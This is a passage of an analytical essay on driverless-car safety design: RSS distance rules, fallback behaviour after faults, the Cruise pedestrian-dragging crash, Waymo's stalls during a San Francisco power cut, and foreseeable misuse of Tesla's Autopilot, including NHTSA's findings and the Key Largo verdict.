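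RSS translates this duty of care into minimum distances. While the car keeps them, its planning software may pursue speed, comfort or anything else. When a gap becomes too short, the car has to carry out a prescribed "proper response", such as braking. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula for the gap behind another vehicle, which in simpler notation is

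d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c.

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The response time of the rear car is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate before it responds. The last two letters stand for braking: b is the least that the rear car will manage and c the most that the front car could. (If d comes out negative, the required gap is zero.)

For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 metres before it responds, reaching 21.5 m/s, and another 57.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 43 metres.

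If the developers assume the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls to about 24 metres. The shorter gap also lets a road carry more traffic. With 5-metre cars, a lane at this speed carries about 2,500 cars an hour, compared with about 1,500 at the longer gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues favoured hard limits because engineers can verify them by mathematical proof. They calculated that a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show statistically that its cars cause no more than one death per billion hours. It would also have to start again after any change to the planning software, since nobody could be sure that the change was harmless. Waymo's August 2025 release supports this last point, because a change to one part of the software altered behaviour around school buses. The change would not have affected a hard limit outside the prediction software. But somebody has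 to think of each limit and specify it, and a rule on following distance, for example, does not protect a child in front of a bus.

### Can strict rules freeze a car?

A car that follows a strict ranking of objectives might never move. Suppose turning at a junction carries a 2 in 10 million chance of a collision, and waiting carries a 1 in 10 million chance. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the car will wait, and it will do the same at each later gap. Progress ranks lower, so it matters only when the risks are equal, which almost never happens when the software measures risk precisely.

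A car can also freeze for a different reason, because every option breaks some rule, and rulebooks handle this easily. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks have "*no* concept of infeasibility", so the car always picks the least bad outcome. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes software that relaxes rules step by step, according to their priority, until it finds a path. Neither method helps at the junction, where waiting breaks only the rule about progress.

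Wongpiromsarn's answer in March 2026 was to give each rule a threshold of acceptable risk. The violation becomes

max(risk − threshold, 0),

so every option below the threshold counts as equally good. With a threshold of one in a million, turning and waiting tie on collisions, and progress decides in favour of turning. If no option is below the threshold, the car picks the one with the least risk.

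Developers can also choose how to measure the risk for each rule. An average can hide a rare disaster among thousands of uneventful outcomes. A common alternative is *conditional value at risk*, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies this measure to a simulated highway merge, with rules on collisions, rear braking, headway and comfort. Its planning algorithm can stop early and report how far its choice might be from the best one, which is useful when a car has little time to decide. A simulation can show that such planning is practical but not which thresholds people should accept.

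Thresholds also bring back some of the weakness of a weighted sum, because the decision depends on a predicted probability. If developers let a car pass a school bus whenever the predicted chance of active signals is below 1%, the car will pass the stop arm when it wrongly predicts a 0.5% chance. Thresholds are necessary for a rule such as avoiding collisions, since no moving car can reduce that risk to zero. They are harder to justify for the school bus rule, because the car can nearly always obey it by waiting a little longer.

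A hard limit on distance can also hold up a car in dense traffic, where other drivers will move into a 43-metre gap and the car must drop back each time to restore it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, adds that the prescribed responses can make the ride uncomfortable and use more fuel. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wanted "agile" driving, because a very defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, so they had the car plan for reasonable behaviour by others rather than the worst that is physically possible.

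### Limits that depend on other people

A guarantee that assumes reasonable behaviour fails when someone behaves unreasonably or is unlucky. The 43-metre gap assumes that the car in front needs 25 metres to stop. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car behind needs 68 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². With only 43, it would hit the wreck at about 50 km/h. It would stop in time if it could brake at 8 m/s², which is possible on a good dry road but not on a wet one.

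The proofs have similar conditions. The 2022 introduction works through the following-distance rule for two cars travelling in the same direction in a single lane, with a "no comet" assumption that nothing else will suddenly interfere. The rule also assumes that both cars' positions and speeds are known. If the sensors miss the car in front, the software will treat the road as clear and won't apply the limit.

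Supporters of RSS can reply that every method relies on assumptions about other people. In the RSS formula, these assumptions are numbers that a regulator can read and dispute, whereas in a weighted sum, many of them are inside a prediction model, where a routine update may change them without anyone noticing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values open and asked for early discussions with regulators to settle them.

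That seems the stronger position, but the discussions have not settled the numbers. In 2022 IEEE, an association of electrical engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the kinds of assumption about other road users a safety model should consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not specify their values. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard while one programs its cars to keep 24 metres from the car in front and the other 43.

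## What the system should do when it cannot continue

A driverless car sometimes has to abandon its trip because a sensor fails, a tyre bursts, it hits something, or conditions move outside its operational design domain (ODD). Its response is called the *fallback*, and a Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This requirement is weaker than its name suggests. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so a car can meet the definition without choosing the least risky place to stop.

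Developers need to treat the fallback as a separate objective because it changes the order of the goals. On a normal trip, the car should make progress and avoid stopping in a traffic lane. Once the car has lost most of its steering, reaching the destination no longer matters, and stopping in the lane may be the best remaining option. Other goals become important, such as letting passengers out, leaving room for an ambulance and stopping where staff can collect the car. nuTonomy's example rulebook puts "do not stay blocked" at the top, which suits a working car behind an obstacle but would be dangerous just after a collision.

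### Where to stop

The robotaxi company Cruise sorted faults into five "degraded states" according to how well the car could still drive. Cruise (2024) describes them in an investigation report that it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works for the rest of the shift |
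| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

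The less the car can do, the sooner it stops. This is sensible, but the best stop also depends on where the car is.

Stopping in the lane is the wrong choice just past a blind bend on a fast road, even though it is the easiest manoeuvre for a damaged car. According to research cited in the Cruise report, drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver travelling at 65 mph who brakes at 7 m/s² therefore needs roughly 120 to 150 metres to react and stop. If the bend hides the stationary car until the last 80 metres, the driver will hit it.

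Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to cross whatever lies between it and the kerb, such as a cycle lane. Pulling over is a bad idea if the sensors on that side have failed or somebody may be under the car.

Pulling off into a car park or side street is often best for everyone else. But this option requires the most driving, so it is wrong for a car that has failing brakes or is already somewhere it should not be. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger whose Waymo entered a freeway work zone and, he said, drove along the construction lane at 70 mph while nobody answered his call for help. The car eventually stopped in a residential neighbourhood, which was a good place to stop, but slowing to a crawl inside the work zone would have put fewer people at risk on the way.

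### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic made her pause. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

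A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph and seriously injured her.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company designed the system to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. The car automatically either stayed put or pulled over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

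Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced how the software misclassified the crash. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software looked up where it had been tracking the object just before impact. By then the relevant lidars could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side collision, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place and drove on.

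Exponent found no broken part and no software fault that could have contributed. The system treated anything it hit other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the developers had allowed for mistakes about what the car had hit, but not enough for mistakes about where the pedestrian was. The car had just lost track of someone, and its fallback used the same tracking to determine that it could move.

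An unrelated check ended the dragging. Her body held back one of the wheels, the software detected that the wheels were turning at different rates, and the car entered a degraded state and stopped. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel check worked because it didn't depend on knowing where she was. This suggests that, as a general rule, a fallback should not rely on a judgement that may just have failed. After a collision, the car should move only if separate evidence shows that it is safe, such as a camera view under the car or a report from a person who has looked at the scene.

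Koopman recommends that the car locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, and one reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, but the car was already moving.

A car waiting in a lane blocks traffic and may cause a second crash. That is a weak objection to waiting on this street, where the limit was 25 mph. A driver at that speed who responds in 1.5 seconds can stop within about 26 metres, and the wait would probably have lasted seconds. The objection would be stronger on a freeway. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars, and Koopman suspects that this encouraged the quick pullover, although he offers no design document that proves it.

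Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid it, but Koopman thinks Exponent's figures show that braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in the lane would have prevented it. They agree about the car's second movement. Exponent says an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

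### What became of Cruise

Cruise submitted recall 23E-086, covering 950 units of the driving software, on 2 November 2023. The remedy was a software update, and Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the new version. After reviewing old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

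The crash gives a rough check on that range. Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles by then. The chance of at least one such collision in the first five million miles is about 39% if they happen once per 10 million miles, and about 5% if they happen once per 100 million. One crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher rate better. Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Even at the lower rate, a fleet with Cruise's fault could expect about one such collision over that distance, and at the higher rate about ten.

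The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

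### The San Francisco power cut

Staying still and waiting for a person, which looked like the cautious choice after the Cruise crash, works poorly when many cars need help at once. During the power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff a backlog of requests for confirmation about dark traffic lights, and each car that had sent one waited until someone answered.

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars detected dark signals from about noon and at first had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending requests faster than staff could answer them, and some waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to move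 the remaining cars manually. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion.

According to the city, the stops disrupted emergency services and public transit. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Firefighters on their way to the substation fire that had caused the power cut had to move a Waymo out of the road. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it also thinks its records miss many incidents.

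Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Cancelling rides doesn't remove cars from the street, because they still have to drive past more dark signals to park.

A shared cause can quickly overwhelm remote staff. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, about eight need help at once, and more than 20 do so less than 0.02% of the time, so a team of 20 is almost always enough. But a power cut affects many cars at once. If a quarter of them request help together, the 20 staff receive 207 requests. At 30 seconds per request, the last car waits about five minutes, and a car helped through one junction where the traffic lights are out may soon need help at the next.

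Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and that they had worked in smaller outages. The checks became unsuitable as the fleet grew, so developers have to reassess a fallback when they add cars, even if each car's software stays the same.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The car's specification was also part of the cause, because it required the car to keep waiting for an answer. Waymo has since changed both its operations and its cars' behavior. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

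These changes address power cuts but not other causes that can stop several cars at once. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### How regulators responded

When the CPUC questioned Waymo in January 2026, the company's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the figures three weeks later but argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's new rules to address.

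San Francisco's agencies disagreed and asked the state to require every operator to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size, test it in exercises with the city and update it as the fleet grows. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. The agencies have the better case, since Waymo says its checks had not kept up with its scale.

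In July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA demanded urgent fixes after documenting several incidents in which driverless cars blocked ambulances and fire engines or entered emergency scenes, according to OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026). CarPro reports that the agency refused to treat emergency scenes as rare "edge cases".

### When nobody answers

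Remote assistants usually advise a car and leave the driving to its software. The Machine Herald (2026), summarising reports by TechCrunch, puts Waymo's team at about 70 people in the United States and the Philippines. Assistants can supply the separate judgement that Cruise's car lacked, but relying on them has weaknesses. An assistant may give a wrong answer, as one did about the school bus in Austin, or may answer late. The request may also never arrive if mobile networks fail, as they did during the December power cut, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

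More staff would shorten the queue, but the order in which they answer requests matters too. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis that night. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they could release a car that still can't move because the one in front of it is waiting. Staff therefore need to see the whole fleet and first release the cars that are blocking a junction or an ambulance.

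A car can also wait only as long as its battery lasts. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday. A car with a flat battery can't pull over even when someone tells it to. Developers should make a waiting car find a parking place while it still has enough charge to reach one.

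The specification therefore has to say what a car does if nobody answers, and the right default depends on the question. A car that has hit somebody should stay where it is until someone answers, because moving could be fatal and blocking one lane is acceptable by comparison. A car at a dark signal can wait at the stop line, which is much better than stopping in the middle of the junction, as Fortune (2025) reports some Waymos did. If nobody replies within, say, 30 seconds, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop, cross slowly when the way is clear and park at the first suitable place. Some cars would then cross at a working red light that the software mistook for a dark one, so the developers need to know how often it makes this mistake. Before relying on the rule, they should simulate the whole fleet in a blacked-out district with no remote staff, and count how many junctions and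 ambulance routes the cars block.

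## Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The human driver is the fallback for a driver-assistance system, so its developers have to predict what drivers will do with it, including things the maker told them not to do.

### Use, misuse, abuse and error

*Intended use* is the use the maker designed and sold the system for, under the conditions it stated. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is predictable use outside those limits. *Deliberate abuse* is knowingly defeating the system's purpose or safeguards, such as by rewiring a car to silence its alarms. An *error* is something a person didn't mean to do, such as pressing the wrong pedal.

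These categories overlap. For each pair, the table gives a case that is hard to classify, using an imaginary feature that steers on motorways and checks for a hand on the steering wheel.

| Pair | Hard case | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use or misuse | A driver switches it on on a dual carriageway with a few side roads | How precisely the maker defined "motorway" |
| Misuse or abuse | The feature locks out an inattentive driver, who stops, restarts the car and switches it on again | Whether a restart, which any driver may do, counts as defeating a safeguard |
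| Misuse or error | A driver pushes the accelerator to the floor and hits a house | Whether the driver wanted more speed or meant to brake |
| Intended use or error | A driver holds the wheel, as instructed, but nudges it and turns off the steering without noticing | Whether such a nudge is a normal part of holding a wheel |
| Intended use or abuse | A driver covers the cabin camera for privacy but watches the road | Whether the maker made the camera a condition of use |
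| Abuse or error | The feature registers a heavy ornament on the wheel as a hand | Whether the driver knows |

The house is based on a real case. Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that a Tesla killed a grandmother in her home in June 2026, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed. This suggests that the self-driving software didn't cause the crash, but the pedal data alone can't show what the driver was trying to do, which may matter a great deal in court. Developers can predict both accidental and deliberate presses, and one measure, such as limiting acceleration when a wall is just ahead, could help with both.

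### The wording in standards and law

The car industry's main standard on this subject is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers danger from systems whose specification or performance falls short even though no part is broken, including danger from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its examples of human problems are a driver who pays no attention while using a Level 2 system and one who thinks a function is on when it is off, which is called *mode confusion*. The standard therefore groups many predictable errors with misuse.

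The 2019 and 2022 editions of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* both exclude what ISO calls *feature abuse*, but they describe it differently. The 2019 edition describes it as an "intentional alteration to the system operation". The 2022 edition describes it as "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", although its introduction also keeps the older exclusion of intentional alterations.

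The 2022 wording could exclude much more than the 2019 wording. A driver who reads a book while the car steers has altered nothing, so the 2019 exclusion doesn't apply. Under the 2022 wording, a maker could argue that the driver deliberately and clearly violated the intended use. That argument is hard to reconcile with ISO's own example of the inattentive driver, so the better interpretation is that reading a book remains in scope. ISO has marked the 2022 edition for revision and could clarify the point then.

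The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines it as use "not intended in the instructions for use" that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation differ mainly in what counts as intended use. The AI Act includes the maker's promotional material and sales statements, whereas the Machinery Regulation refers to the instructions. Suppose a maker advertises a robot mower as safe around children but warns in the manual that children must stay indoors. A parent who mows with children in the garden misuses the mower according to the manual, but arguably uses it as intended according to the advertisement. ISO's definition of foreseeable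 misuse explicitly excludes deliberate acts, but neither law's does, so a maker can't dismiss a predictable act merely because the user did it on purpose.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's definitions have applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems that use this definition come later. The 2024 text set August 2026 for most of these systems and August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates. Neither law directly governs driver assistance in passenger cars, because the Machinery Regulation excludes road vehicles and the AI Act leaves them largely to the EU's vehicle approval rules.

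### Direct and indirect misuse

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 has a clause on analysing "direct or indirect misuse", and the 2019 edition explains the idea. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour by the system. For example, a driver switches on a motorway feature in a town, and the car drives through a junction because the feature was never designed to stop at one.

*Indirect* misuse causes harm only in combination with something else. A driver who looks at a phone doesn't change how the car behaves, but can't correct it if it fails to brake for a stopped lorry. If the system mishandles m hazards per million kilometres and the driver fails to correct it with probability i, the number of crashes per million kilometres is

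m × i.

If m is 100 and i is 1%, there is one crash per million kilometres. Suppose the next version of the software halves m to 50, but drivers come to trust it and i rises to 3%. The rate is now 1.5, so the better software has led to more crashes. Developers who measure only m will think they have made the car safer.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is one example on the road. This Level 2 system combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and following distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA upgraded an earlier Autopilot inquiry to investigation EA22002 in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024.

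Investigators reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. They had video and detailed vehicle data for many of the earlier crashes, and relied more on Tesla's accounts for the later ones. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| How NHTSA sorted the crashes | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
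| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have turned off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The crash involved a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 | 7 |
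| There was too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the first three rows, which contain 467 crashes. According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024), foreseeable misuse played "an apparent role" in at least 13 fatal crashes.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. This time was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in eight. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, so in more than half of these crashes an attentive driver at that speed could have stopped in time.

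In 82% of 135 incidents with suitable data, drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. This figure describes crashes, not ordinary Autopilot use, because drivers who brake in time to avoid a crash aren't in the sample. NHTSA also found that drivers crashed while satisfying Tesla's check on attention. Together, these findings show that the check was inadequate.

The investigators compared Autopilot with similar systems from other makers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it afterwards. Tesla's design therefore discouraged drivers from helping to steer, although it relied on them to supervise. The design also helps explain the 111 crashes in which drivers apparently turned off Autosteer without realising.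 NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after Autosteer was turned off.

NHTSA could not calculate how often cars crash on Autopilot. Tesla's cars largely report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device goes off, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve airbags. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how Autopilot crashes happened, which is all a defect finding needs, but weak evidence of how Autopilot compares with ordinary driving.

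### The recall and the second inquiry

In December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. Tesla did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and said it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. But it accepted in the same filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", so NHTSA could describe the two sides' conclusions as aligned.

The remedy was a software update. According to Tesla, as quoted by Teslarati, it included more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still switch Autosteer on outside those highways.

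By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent, but it doesn't show that the update worked. NHTSA had opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the day it closed the investigation, and the query still appears to be open. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. According to the same document, part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. An optional, easily reversed safeguard mostly protects people who already want to drive carefully.

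The 20 crashes in just over four months can't fairly be compared, as a measure of progress, with the 216 crashes from the year to August 2023 that NHTSA had sorted into the same three categories. Tesla was still installing the update during the four-month period, crash reports can arrive late, and NHTSA didn't present the 20 as a complete count.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes NHTSA's finding from a test of Tesla's recall update. With the cabin camera obscured, the agency could not identify any difference in when warnings began before and after the update. A driver could apparently undo the improvement in warning timing by covering the camera.

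### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The most detailed public account is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom wrote it to decide whether a jury should hear the case, so she interpreted disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. But Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed on most of the facts relevant here.

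Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads" and fully attentive drivers. McGee was on an undivided two-lane rural road where pedestrians walked and cars often stopped at the side. The software distinguished between types of road and limited cruise control to 45 mph because the car wasn't on a highway, but it still allowed Autosteer.

McGee pressed the accelerator. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering. Just over a minute later, it crashed. Tesla and the plaintiffs dispute which functions the accelerator turned off, but a driver could easily feel the car steering and assume it would also brake.

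The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 62 mph and was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. Hard braking from that speed would have taken about 55 metres, so McGee could not have stopped in time even if he had reacted instantly. He admitted that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds.

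In three months of ownership, the driver had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive because he had ignored its warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autosteer on again. On the day of the crash he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

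In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that also supports Tesla, lists the case as pending.

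### Must makers design for misuse?

The case for making Tesla partly responsible for misuse of Autopilot follows ordinary negligence law. *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Hartzog and Smart, 2017) explains that courts compare a foreseeable risk with the burden of guarding against it, and that makers have to anticipate reasonable misuse. The case against Tesla has three premises: it could predict the misuse, it could have reduced the misuse without undue burden, and warnings alone were not enough.

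There is strong evidence that the misuse was predictable. About two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB responded to a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash by recommending that makers of Level 2 systems limit them to the conditions they were designed for and improve how they detect driver inattention. Tesla also had McGee's own record of Autopilot strikeouts.

Tesla argues that the driver, McGee, accepted responsibility. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's statement that the crash "was caused by a distracted driver". McGee had agreed to keep his hands on the wheel, and he testified that he knew it was his job to stop at stop signs. That is a good reason to blame him, and the jury gave him two-thirds of the responsibility, but his agreement didn't make his behaviour less predictable. The two people beside the Tahoe had made no such agreement.

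A better objection is that the crash might have happened without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without it, and other drivers have run the same stop sign. Bloom replied that a cause need not be the only one, and that there was enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. One crash can't show how often Autopilot has that effect. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes make the effect more plausible, but they can't show how often it occurs without a crash rate.

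Cost is harder to assess. The US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure for the value of a statistical life is $11.6 million. At that value, the 14 deaths in the frontal crashes NHTSA examined come to about $162 million, or $80 for each recalled car. A measure that prevented half of those deaths would be worth about $40 a car, before counting injuries. Tesla could probably have restricted Autosteer by road type for less, since the software already had the information. But some owners would pay more than $40 to use Autosteer on rural roads, and losing that use is also a cost. How much that loss should count is a moral question, because the owner gets the convenience while people at the roadside bear part of the risk.

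The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that road-type restrictions and camera monitoring were not customary in 2019, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. It adds that Tesla could have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, which would be a perverse incentive. The plaintiffs point out that General Motors already prevented its Super Cruise system from working outside its operational design domain. Both claims can be true, but whether a precaution was feasible depends on whether anyone could take it, and General Motors had already restricted where its system worked.

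Stricter monitoring may also annoy people so much that they switch the system off, which would matter if the system makes attentive drivers safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attentive drivers with assistance crash 0.8 times as often as drivers without it, and inattentive ones 2.5 times as often. If 5% of assisted driving is inattentive, assisted drivers crash 0.885 times as often on average. If stricter monitoring cuts the inattentive share to 1%, the average falls to 0.817. Up to 37% of assisted driving could then become unassisted before the benefit of stricter monitoring disappeared. However, the people who switch off might also be the ones most likely to pick up a phone anyway. To make this objection convincing, a maker would need real data on crash rates, inattention and who switches off. If assistance doesn't make attentive drivers safer, the objection fails, because they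 lose no safety benefit by switching it off.

The remaining premise is that Tesla's warnings were not enough. Tesla required drivers to accept Autosteer's limits before first using it, showed them a reminder each time they used it, and included several pages of warnings in the manual. The Chamber of Commerce argues that adults already know they must watch the road, and that more warnings would only lead people to ignore them.

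McGee's testimony suggests why a driver can understand a warning and still rely on the system. He knew that the car wasn't self-driving and that he was responsible, but he believed it would stop for a parked car, so he had understood the general warning without learning this specific limit. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom let the claim about warnings proceed partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on a touchscreen.

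By contrast, one of Tesla's commercials stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. In a fleet of two million cars, the same share would be about 140,000 drivers.

The Chamber's point about excessive warnings in fact supports the premise, because if people stop reading warnings as makers add more, makers have to change the design instead. On the evidence so far, all three premises hold for Autopilot as Tesla sold it in 2019, though the premise about cost is the least certain. The appeal may still succeed on a point of Florida law, such as the size of the punitive damages, but that would not affect this conclusion.

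### How quickly a driver monitor must react

A monitor that measures force on the steering wheel can detect a hand but not where the driver is looking. A camera pointed at the driver's face can track the eyes, although sunglasses or darkness may prevent this. With either monitor, developers must decide how long a driver may be inattentive before the alarm sounds.

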